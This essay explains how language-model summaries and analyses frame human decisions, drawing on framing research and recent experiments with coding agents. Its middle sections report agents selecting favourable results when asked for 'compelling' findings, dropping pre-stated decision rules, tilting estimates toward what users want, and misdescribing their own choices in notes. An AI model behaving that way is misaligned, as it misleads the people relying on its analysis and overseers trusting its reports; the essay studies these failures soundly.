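# How language models' framings influence human judgement

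## What it means to frame a problem, interpret data and anchor a judgement

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to written requests. People use these models, through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look things up and to write code, where a wrong answer often comes to light eventually. They also ask the models to make sense of unclear problems or untidy data, and those answers are harder to check. For instance, a manager might paste in a year of customer complaints and ask what is going wrong.

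A question like that calls for interpretation, and it may have several good answers. The manager reads the model's answer first, and perhaps reads no other. Research on how such answers affect people's decisions is young, and it borrows most of its concepts from psychologists' older experiments on wording and first guesses and from aviation researchers' older studies of automatic warnings. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe language models as "thought partners" and argue that our understanding of how people deal with them in that role lags behind their rapid adoption.

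### One pile of complaints, two readings

Suppose a bus operator has 200 passenger complaints and enough money for one improvement. Of these complaints, 110 mention lateness, 80 mention feeling unsafe at the stop, and 50 mention both. The remaining 60 are about other things. The manager gives the complaints to a language model and asks what passengers are most unhappy about.

To produce a simple ranking, the model has to put each complaint under one heading, and the 50 mixed complaints could go under either.

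| Where the 50 mixed complaints go | Lateness | Safety | What the result points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under lateness | 110 | 30 | More buses |
| Under safety | 60 | 80 | Better lighting at stops |

The 50 complaints could be filed under lateness, because a passenger whose bus arrives on time hardly waits at the stop, so punctual buses would deal with both grievances. They could also be filed under safety, because fear is the more serious grievance. An extra quarter of an hour at a well-lit stop is a nuisance, but the same wait in the dark may make someone stop taking the bus altogether. Both choices are defensible, which here means roughly that a careful person could write down either rule in advance and apply it to every complaint. This standard rules out many other choices, such as filing the 50 under rude drivers.

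Deciding where to put the 50 is an *analytic choice*, a decision made while analysing data, such as what to measure or which cases to include. Expert analysts working with an AI agent in a 2026 trial also faced such choices. The conclusion that passengers mainly want punctual buses is a *reading* (or interpretation), meaning one way of understanding a problem or a body of data. What to buy is an *underdetermined decision*, because the evidence supports more than one defensible answer.

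There are other reasonable ways to count the mixed complaints, and they add to the list of defensible answers. Counting them under both headings gives lateness 110 and safety 80, which keeps lateness in front but cuts its lead from 80 to 30. Counting them as a separate group gives 60 for lateness alone, 30 for safety alone and 50 for both, and might suggest a third use for the money, such as a more reliable evening service at the worst stops. The operator could also ring the 50 passengers, or check what time of day they were waiting. That evidence would help up to a point, but it cannot settle whether a common nuisance should outrank a rarer fright, which is part of what the manager is deciding.

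### Same facts in other words, or other facts

A *frame* is a way of stating a problem that determines what it is about, which facts matter and which options people consider. For example, asking "Why are our buses late?" treats complaints about a bus service as complaints about punctuality before anyone has looked at any data.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, compared seven definitions of framing from different authors and found two distinct uses. Some authors mean frames in communication, the words and presentation that a speaker chooses. Others mean frames in thought, a person's own understanding of a situation. The definition above concerns communication, but the bus manager's judgement depends on how a frame on the screen becomes a frame in thought, which does not happen automatically. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions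 and the Psychology of Choice*, held that the wording of a problem controls only part of the frame a person adopts, and that norms, habits and personal characteristics account for the rest.

Tversky and Kahneman's paper contains the best-known experiment on *equivalence framing*, which states the same facts in different words. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three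 chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. If the reference point is that everyone dies, the programmes offer gains. People value saving 200 lives more than a third as much as saving 600, so the certain 200 looks better than the gamble. If the reference point is that everyone lives, the programmes bring losses. The pain of 400 deaths is more than two-thirds of the pain of 600, so the gamble looks better. People also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than the stated figures warrant, which strengthens both preferences.

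Nobody in either group made a clear mistake, because a sensible person could prefer either the certain programme or the gamble. The inconsistency shows only when someone compares the two groups. In another problem from the same paper, most people did make a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman offered people two money choices at once, and 73% picked a pair that together gave a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% picked the pair that gave a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined gambles to a new group of 86 people, all of them took the better pair. Framing can therefore lead people into error, but it can also move them from one acceptable answer to another, as in the disease problem, which the bus manager's situation resembles.

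*Emphasis framing* highlights different facts about the same issue. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) gives the example of homelessness, which a politician can describe as a wrong done to children or as a cost to emergency services. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, where people's opinions can depend on whether they hear about free speech or public safety. Emphasis framing can also change people's reasons for a judgement without changing the judgement itself. Druckman describes work by Kinder and Sanders in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under two different frames, but drew on racial attitudes under one and on their own group's interests under the other.

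Both kinds of framing are easy to produce from the complaints. "110 of the 200 complaints mention late buses" and "90 of the 200 complaints do not mention late buses" are equivalent. For emphasis, compare two short summaries that a model might write:

- Of 200 complaints, 110 mention late buses. Another 30 mention feeling unsafe at the stop.
- Of 200 complaints, 80 mention feeling unsafe at the stop. Another 60 mention late buses.

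Every statement in both versions is true, yet a manager who saw only the version about late buses would be more likely to buy buses, and one who saw only the version about safety would be more likely to buy lamps. A frame can therefore steer a decision without any falsehood. Neither version lets the reader work out that 50 complaints mention both problems, which would have shown that the complaints could be framed in more than one way.

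Equivalence and emphasis framing overlap more than they seem to. Brugman cites Sher and McKenzie's argument that logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. A speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, gives listeners a hint about the speaker's own view. Someone reading a model's summary may likewise infer a view from its wording, whether or not the wording reflects one.

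*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. Druckman, reviewing the earlier literature, thought that citizens on the whole use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. So whoever states the problem does not necessarily control the outcome. Still, a manager who reads only one summary sees no competing frame, and the experiments found larger effects under that condition. The figures do not carry over directly, however, because voters in an experiment are in a different position from a manager with a budget.

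Framing also affects the models themselves. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 real texts with a clear positive or negative sentiment, recast each in a positive or negative light, and asked people and eleven language models to judge the result. The models' responses to the recasting correlated with people's responses at 0.52 or higher, and positive recasting moved both groups more than negative recasting did. Judging sentiment is a narrow task, but the finding makes it plausible that the manager's own wording of a question influences the model's answer before the manager reads it.

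### The pull of a first answer

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first value or first reading on a later judgement, even when the person has reason to ignore it. Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate.

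The group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that started from 65 gave a median of 45, even though both had watched the number come off a wheel and had good reason to disregard it. Rewarding people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman put this down to insufficient adjustment: people start from the initial value, move away from it and stop too soon. The starting value need not come from outside. In another experiment they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. (The correct answer is 40,320.)

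Unlike a number on a wheel, a model's reading of the complaints deserves some weight, which makes anchoring harder to recognise. Suppose the manager starts with 110 against 30 and then learns about the 50 mixed complaints. If the manager is anchored, their revised view will stay closer to "lateness, by a long way" than it would have if the other row of the table had come first. No single manager could detect this from their own experience, because each sees only one order of events.

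The evidence also has a gap, because the 1974 experiments used numerical questions with correct answers, while a reading is a piece of prose with no correct version to measure it against. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers on generative AI, describes a study that comes closer, since advertisements have no correct version either. Chen and Chan had people write advertisements with a language model as ghostwriter, and the model's initial drafts influenced them so strongly that their advertisements were less varied.

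### Why overreliance is the wrong word for this

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that this bias produces. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence that contradicts it.

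Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, and gave some of them an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although Skitka had told them that their gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it.

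Experience may not offer much protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this literature, describes a closely related lapse called automation complacency, which occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

Skitka could count errors because the gauges showed the right answer. The concept of *overreliance* also assumes that there is a right answer to check against. Passi and colleagues lay out the usual scheme as a grid, based on whether the machine's output is correct and whether the user accepts it. Accepting an incorrect output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. They add that most studies, if not all, assume that a ground truth exists, and that for generative AI it may not be available.

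On that grid, the bus manager who accepts the model's result has not over-relied on it, whether the model files the 50 complaints under lateness or under safety, because either filing faithfully applies a defensible rule. But the operator buys buses in the first case and lamps in the second. The model's choice therefore decides how the operator spends its money, and the manager may never know that there was a choice.

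Fok and Weld, whom Passi and colleagues discuss, propose a looser definition that judges reliance by whether the machine could be expected to outperform the person, regardless of the outcome in a particular case. If a machine is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person does well to follow the machine, even when it turns out to be wrong. But applying this definition still requires a record of how often each has been right, and nobody can compile such a record for the question of whether fear matters more than delay.

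Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to describing the problem. They define overreliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable, and they note that overreliance is harder to detect and potentially more consequential where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. The term could be broadened along these lines to include the bus manager's case, but it would then cover two problems with different remedies. A better error-checker helps a manager who has accepted a false figure, but not one who has accepted a true but partial summary.

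Even without a right answer, researchers can measure how far advice moves a person's judgement. One measure that Ibrahim and colleagues review is the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their initial judgement and the advice. Say the manager meant to put 40% of the money into buses, the model's reading supports 80%, and the manager settles on 70%. The manager has moved 30 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.75. The figure shows that the model's answer had influence, but not whether the influence was good. Nor does it show whether the manager, in signing the order, only approved the reading or also endorsed it, which means accepting it as one's own after considering it against live alternatives.

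### What a model's reading is good for

The manager still has good reasons to give the complaints to the model. Reading 200 of them carefully would take an afternoon or more, and a model can sort them in moments. The sorted list also has headings and counts, so people can question why a given complaint was put where it was, which they couldn't do when the manager had only an overall impression.

A model can also supply readings that the person had not thought of. Without the model's frame, the person would usually still have a frame of their own. Tversky and Kahneman's remark about norms and habits implies that a manager who has spent twenty years on timetables is likely to see a timetable problem, and might have filed the 50 under lateness without noticing. A model that mentions the 80 frightened passengers helps that manager.

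However, Passi and colleagues observe that large amounts of new and impressive text are tiring to evaluate, and that users often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead of evaluating the text. Checking the arithmetic would not be enough for the bus manager, because the arithmetic is right under both codings. The manager would have to ask how the model treated the complaints that fit two headings, but would have no reason to ask after reading a summary that reports only 110 and 30.

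## How language models settle on one reading, and what their developers ask of them

The model counted the 50 mixed complaints under lateness in the bus manager's summary, although nobody had told it to. Several steps led from the manager's question to that summary. Experiments have demonstrated some of them, and researchers infer others from how developers build and train the models.

### From a question to a single answer

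A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the reply and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

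The wording of the question affects all of these probabilities. The manager asked "What are passengers most unhappy about?", which encourages an answer that names a single problem. If the manager had asked which problems tend to occur together, the 50 mixed complaints would probably have been the main finding.

Experiments show that wording affects models' answers even when the facts stay the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built 240 scenarios in which someone faces a serious decision about health, money, a career or a legal dispute. They stated the odds either as a gain ("80% chance of success") or as the equivalent loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). With four probability levels and a neutral version of each scenario, this made 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the gain and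 loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

Zhang and colleagues also tested restating the probability in a standard form, which reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7% in a test with repeated prompts. This works because the two wordings are mathematically equivalent, so restating them doesn't change their meaning. The bus manager's question has no such standard form, because "Why are our buses late?" and "Why do passengers feel unsafe?" are different questions.

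The software picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that after reading the complaints a model has a 60% probability of opening with delays and a 40% probability of opening with safety. If ten managers sent the same file and question, about four would get the answer about safety. Each would see one answer, with no sign that another had been likely. Researchers have repeatedly shown that identical prompts can lead to different conclusions, as the experiments below illustrate.

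Once the model has written that passengers are mainly frustrated by delays, it computes the probabilities of the next words from text that includes that sentence. A continuation that fits the sentence is usually more probable than one that contradicts it, so the model is more likely to put the mixed complaints under lateness. This dependence on earlier text is how the models work, but how strongly an opening sentence fixes the reading of untidy data is an inference, because the experiments below compare finished analyses and don't vary the first sentence. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to drop a first idea.

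When a question leaves something open, the model has to fill the gap, and it often follows common practice. In *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*, Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, asked Claude to estimate how much different features affected people's answers to a survey. Every run reported effects for individuals when Nesta asked for the analysis in R, a programming language popular with statisticians, but the runs reported effects for the population as a whole when it asked for Python. Neither choice is wrong, but they answer different questions, and Nesta had not said which it wanted answered.

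Nesta observed the difference between R and Python and attributes it to the most popular software libraries in each language. That explanation is plausible, but Nesta did not test it separately or report how many runs it made. By the same logic, a model might put each complaint under a single heading because people who sort customer feedback often do, though nobody has tested that either.

Training may add a preference for decisive answers. Developers usually train a model partly on ratings, in which people or other models compare replies, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that raters prefer. If raters prefer one clear answer to a list of possible readings, the model will learn to choose one reading. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Michael Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests a possible reason for such a preference. Raters usually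 judge a reply on the conversation up to that point, so they never see the user come back to correct a misunderstanding. When replies were instead rated by how simulated conversations turned out, the trained models became somewhat better at finding out what each user meant. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that ordinary training causes the problem. Models also don't always prefer to be decisive, since those tested in the study often answered "uncertain" when the format allowed it.

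### Thousands of analyses of the same data

Coding agents make it easier to study these steps. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, write and run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. Researchers can give it the same task hundreds of times and compare the outcomes, which would be very expensive with human analysts.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with three datasets, each paired with a hypothesis. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news show a stronger link between their ideology and their policy positions. The researchers also fixed the quantity the agents had to estimate, but the agents had to decide how to clean the data, which other factors to control for and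 which statistical model to use. They then had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported.

They used four models and five versions of the instructions, which they call personas. One persona was neutral, one told the agent that it suspected the hypothesis was false, and one told the agent that it was convinced the hypothesis was true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis. The stronger of these also told the agent to keep this aim out of its report, and ended with "I DONT CARE HOW."

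Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by another language model, which looked for invented results, wrong quantities and unsuitable methods. Conclusions varied widely even among the runs that passed. On the television question, some runs found a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as how many factors to control for and whether to pool data from different election years. The share of runs concluding that the hypothesis was supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the persona that pushed hardest for support than under the sceptical one.

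Those figures are for the extremes, and few people would write a prompt like the strongest one. The gap between the sceptical and convinced personas was modest. Bertran and colleagues compare the convinced persona to a user who calls a hypothesis plausible, and the search personas to a user who asks for supporting evidence. By that comparison, "I suspect it's the timetable" should shift the bus manager's answer much less than "find me evidence that it's the timetable".

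Even under the same persona, the four models often reached different conclusions about the programmers and the referees, though they agreed more closely about television news. This is some of the best evidence that a model can have a lean, a tendency to favour one defensible reading over another, that nobody asked for. The experiment cannot show which part of training produced the lean.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, checked whether these analyses were defensible, and a human expert might have judged some of them differently. The check rejected 23% of runs under the neutral persona and 57% under the strongest one, so it removed only part of the instructions' effect.

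Human analysts disagree as well. In an earlier study, 29 teams of researchers examined the same data on football referees, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. (A result is "significant" if one at least as strong would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect.) Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one team's written method, which the agents were free to depart from. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so in this case at least, spelling out the main choices removed most of the variation.

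### When the numbers stay the same and the conclusion changes

An analyst makes at least two kinds of choice, first about how to produce the numbers and then about what they mean. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates these into a design layer and a verdict layer. In the bus example, the rule for counting mixed complaints is part of the design layer, and "passengers mainly want punctual buses" is part of the verdict layer.

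In one test, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, analysed whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times from an identical prompt, with no memory of earlier runs and no human help.

The results only partly support the common worry that language models will make everyone's analysis the same. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' answers did not differ much from people's. Most estimates from all three groups could not be distinguished from zero, and on most of the individual policy questions the agents' estimates were spread much like the human ones. Across 174 separate decisions about method, no agent analysis exactly matched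 a human one.

However, running many analyses doesn't guarantee a wide range of them. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how many decisions any two analyses shared, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of analyses by Codex typically scored 0.70, while pairs by human teams or by Claude Code scored about 0.45. Both agents also drew on a narrower set of countries than the human teams did. The agents could search the web, and the human study is well known, so some of their agreement with the human consensus may come from having read about that study.

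The researchers then told each agent to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed some of the agents' methods but had no detectable effect on their estimates or conclusions. Next, the researchers removed the belief from the prompt and told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table compares that instruction with the neutral prompt. A negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

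| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that concluded "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, by an amount that chance could produce, but its conclusions almost completely reversed. The reversal came from the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. A strict rule might require a significant negative effect on at least four of six policy questions before declaring support. A looser rule counts how many estimates point in the right direction, whether or not they are significant. In one run, Claude Code noted that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed the right way and called this support, though the same estimates could have failed the strict rule.

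Claude Code seldom relaxed a rule it had already written down, and more often left the rule out. Under the neutral prompt, ten of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, compared with only two under the instruction to select. A reader who checked the calculations would find no errors, and could discover the problem only by asking what result would have counted against the hypothesis.

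In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, instructions to search for support also made the statistical results look stronger on two of the three datasets, so a prompt can affect the results as well as the verdict. The two groups used different models, tasks and instructions, any of which could explain why their findings differ.

### Cues about the desired result

The instructions so far were fairly blunt, but people more often unintentionally reveal which answer they hope for. In the working draft *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models with invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew the true effect. Prices rose gradually over months, by 7% to 10%, in three of six departments and did not change in the other three.

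The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." The other two prompts began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices", and each asked the model to use the data to show this. Allen and Peterson ran most models 30 times with each prompt, and repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

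The stronger models' estimates generally moved towards the result the user wanted. The change was especially large when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all then reported much smaller increases than under the neutral prompt, where they had been among the most accurate models. Allen and Peterson call accuracy "intelligence" and resistance to such cues "integrity", and conclude that there can be a trade-off between the two.

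They suggest that a model that can see several ways to analyse the data, and can tell what answer a user wants, also has more ways to give that answer. Training on human ratings might make models more likely to do so. This is a conjecture, because the experiment compares finished models and does not vary how developers trained them. Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides accuracy.

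Allen and Peterson's measure of integrity may also exaggerate the trade-off. They take the drop in the estimate between the neutral prompt and the prompt that asks for no effect, and divide it by the neutral estimate. If a model's estimate goes from 2% to 0.5%, it has dropped by three-quarters. But if a weak model finds no effect under either prompt, its estimate hasn't dropped, so it scores as perfectly stable although it is wrong both times.

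Allen and Peterson argue that the words "I want to show" in the prompt should make no difference, just as a calculator should not return 5 for 2 + 2 because someone would like it to. A critic could reply that the prompt goes on to tell the model to show the effect, and that a research assistant given those instructions might reasonably look for the best case for it. Even so, a good assistant would say that it was making a case.

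Although the data had a known truth, they allowed more than one defensible summary. By the end of the period, the average increase across all departments had reached 4.17%, while a standard method that averages over the whole period after the merger gives 1.8%. Both figures are correct. A model could please a hospital company by reporting the lower one without making an error, although many of the shifts that Allen and Peterson observed went further than that.

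### What newer agents do

A finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run earlier in the year, again on immigration and welfare. The prompts gave agents a pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral persona. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were much the same as the earlier team's: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, while 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found that it significantly increased it. With two later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents with a political persona reported a significant result in line with that persona.

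This is evidence that more capable models are not always easier to steer. But the same paper shows that newer agents still select results when the request encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen before looking at the data would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

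GPT-6-Luna's individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran its programs on fresh data, again with no real effect, the programs gave false alarms at about the normal rate, between 4.1% and 5.9%. The problem was that the model looked at many outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, and reported one that happened to look good.

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an agent on smaller samples of the data to measure how much its choice depends on the results. In one test, GPT-6-Luna received data on 46 countries and a request from a pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding. It tried six measures of support for welfare, all of which fell as immigration rose, and led with support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate". That estimate's p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.0123.

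The researchers then gave the agent 1,000 samples of 16 countries each. In half of them, the chosen analysis looked at least as strong as it had originally, and in the other half it looked weaker. An agent that ignored the results would choose this analysis equally often in both halves. GPT-6-Luna chose it in 79 of the 500 samples (15.8%) where it looked at least as strong and in 32 of the 500 (6.4%) where it looked weaker.

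These two rates allow a correction. If there were no real effect, the analysis would look this strong with probability 0.0123 and weaker with probability 0.9877. Among the occasions when the agent chooses to report the analysis, the share in which it looks this strong is therefore

(0.0123 × 0.158) ÷ (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.03.

The corrected p-value is about two and a half times the original but still below 0.05. The finding remains statistically significant, though the evidence for it is weaker than the agent had reported.

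GPT-6-Luna had also written in its notes that trying the other measures was "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The reruns show that an agent's own account of how it chose is unreliable. But the agent stopped after trying six outcomes with one method, when it could have kept searching for the most significant result, and its finding was awkward for the think tank that had asked. In another test, with data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis across the reruns even though the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the results looked favourable.

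When people use a model to interpret data, what they ask for matters a great deal. Recent agents seem fairly resistant to being told what to believe, but much less so to requests for something compelling. Ordinary questions can contain such a request. A user who asks "What is the main message here?" is asking for one finding out of many, and gives the model no reason to mention the rest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

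OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, and both use them in training. OpenAI revises its document, the Model Spec, often and published several editions in 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Later editions may differ in detail from the rules described here.

Under the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, the model should weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the trouble of answering a question. If a request is significantly unclear, the model should generally point this out and ask, or at least state its assumptions. It should not ask about unimportant details or things it can work out from the context. Where possible, it should consider giving an answer that is useful under several plausible interpretations. When its output goes to another program and no person is there to reply, the model should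 usually attempt the task first and mention its assumptions afterwards.

The summary for the bus manager falls short of these rules. It matters how the 50 mixed complaints are filed, and the manager's question doesn't settle it. The model could have dealt with this without asking the manager, by adding one sentence saying that 50 complaints mention both problems and that safety would come first if they were counted under safety.

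Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the goal behind them. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, so the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

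The two documents have similar requirements for balance. The Model Spec asks for an objective point of view by default and a fair description of the significant positions on a disputed topic. It also forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. The constitution asks for balanced information on contested questions and neutral wording. It does not allow Claude to intentionally create false impressions through true statements or selective framing.

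These rules fit political and moral controversies better than the bus complaints. The summary of 110 and 30 misled by omission, but the model had no agenda, and it would be odd to say that it intended to deceive anyone. The order in which to count complaints also doesn't look like a contested question until someone points out that the answer depends on it. For cases like this, the rule about stating assumptions is probably more useful than the rules about balance.

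The constitution also allows for people relying on Claude to do things they can't or don't want to do themselves, but says it matters whether they would approve of this reliance if they thought about it. More broadly, Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well and to respect their right to reach their own conclusions. The Model Spec's rules against steering have a similar aim. Neither document gives a test for whether a summary has left enough of the decision to its reader.

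### Whether models ask, or flag what they assumed

Models may not follow the rules their developers publish. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of conversations between people and language models. They found that the models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Those models are now old, and current ones may ask more often.

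In a more recent example, Nesta gave Claude a stack of untidy administrative spreadsheets and asked for a single consistent dataset. Partway through the series, the organisation that produced the figures had changed what it counted and how. Nesta's prompt mentioned that there might be such changes and told Claude to deal with them "as appropriate". No run produced a comparable series, but Claude presented its result confidently every time. When Nesta named the year of the change, about 20% of runs succeeded, and when it spelled out the new definition, all of them did. Nesta first ran its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change with the later Claude Fable 5.

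Unlike the bus complaints, this case has a wrong answer, but in both, an agent has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it or state an assumption. Claude could do the work here once someone had pointed out exactly what the problem was.

Agents that work alone have nobody to ask, so the fair test for them is whether they state their assumptions. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans included an explicit rule for reaching a conclusion in 11 of 20 neutral runs, and Codex's plans included one in none. An agent can describe its methods thoroughly and still explain little about how it will draw from the numbers the conclusion that most readers act on.

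### The case against always asking

A model can't practically ask whenever a request has more than one reasonable interpretation, because almost every request does. The immigration study involved 174 decisions about method, and no one would answer 174 questions before seeing a result. People would probably start to click through them, as they do with cookie notices, and give the important question no more attention than the trivial ones.

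Often the user also can't answer a clarifying question yet. The manager may have no opinion about mixed complaints before learning that there are 50 of them, and the quickest way to learn that is to attempt the analysis. This is a good argument for making an attempt and stating the assumptions, which the Model Spec prefers in many cases.

A question can also frame a decision, even if it sounds neutral. "Should I count the mixed complaints under lateness or under safety?" gives the manager two options that the model selected and leaves out a third, counting them separately. It also assumes that the complaints are the right evidence for the decision.

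Asking the manager can also shift responsibility to them without improving the decision. If the manager answers "lateness" in a hurry, the operator will have a record that a person chose the rule, though the manager may have given it no more thought than if the model had chosen without asking.

These objections are weaker when a choice changes the outcome. A model that has sorted the complaints can easily try the other filing rules. Moving the 50 mixed complaints puts safety first, so the manager needs to know about them. If lateness came first under every rule, the manager would lose little by not hearing about them. The same test would reduce the 174 decisions in the immigration study to a much shorter list, although it only covers the alternatives that the model tries.

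## How the wording of a summary changes what its reader decides

If the model doesn't state its assumptions, the bus manager has to base the decision on one summary. That summary might misreport the complaints, report them accurately but put lateness first, or be deliberately slanted. Four recent studies measured how much text from language models influences its readers. The kind of text each study tested matters, because a large effect from inaccurate summaries is weak evidence about the effect of accurate ones.

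### Summaries that change the tone of their source

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, labelled every original and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

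The models behind that average varied widely, from 14.5% (Llama-3-8B on reviews) to 45.9% (Qwen3-4B on interviews). The figures for individual models, which average about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews, appear in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and in Alessa and colleagues' replies to their peer reviewers. None of the six models was among the strongest available when the paper came out in December 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

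The labelling is also imperfect. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's own star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of all texts, and its mistakes on an original and on the summary are unrelated, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if every summary were faithful. The mistakes are probably related, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label, so the true figure should be lower. But labelling errors almost certainly account for some of the 26%.

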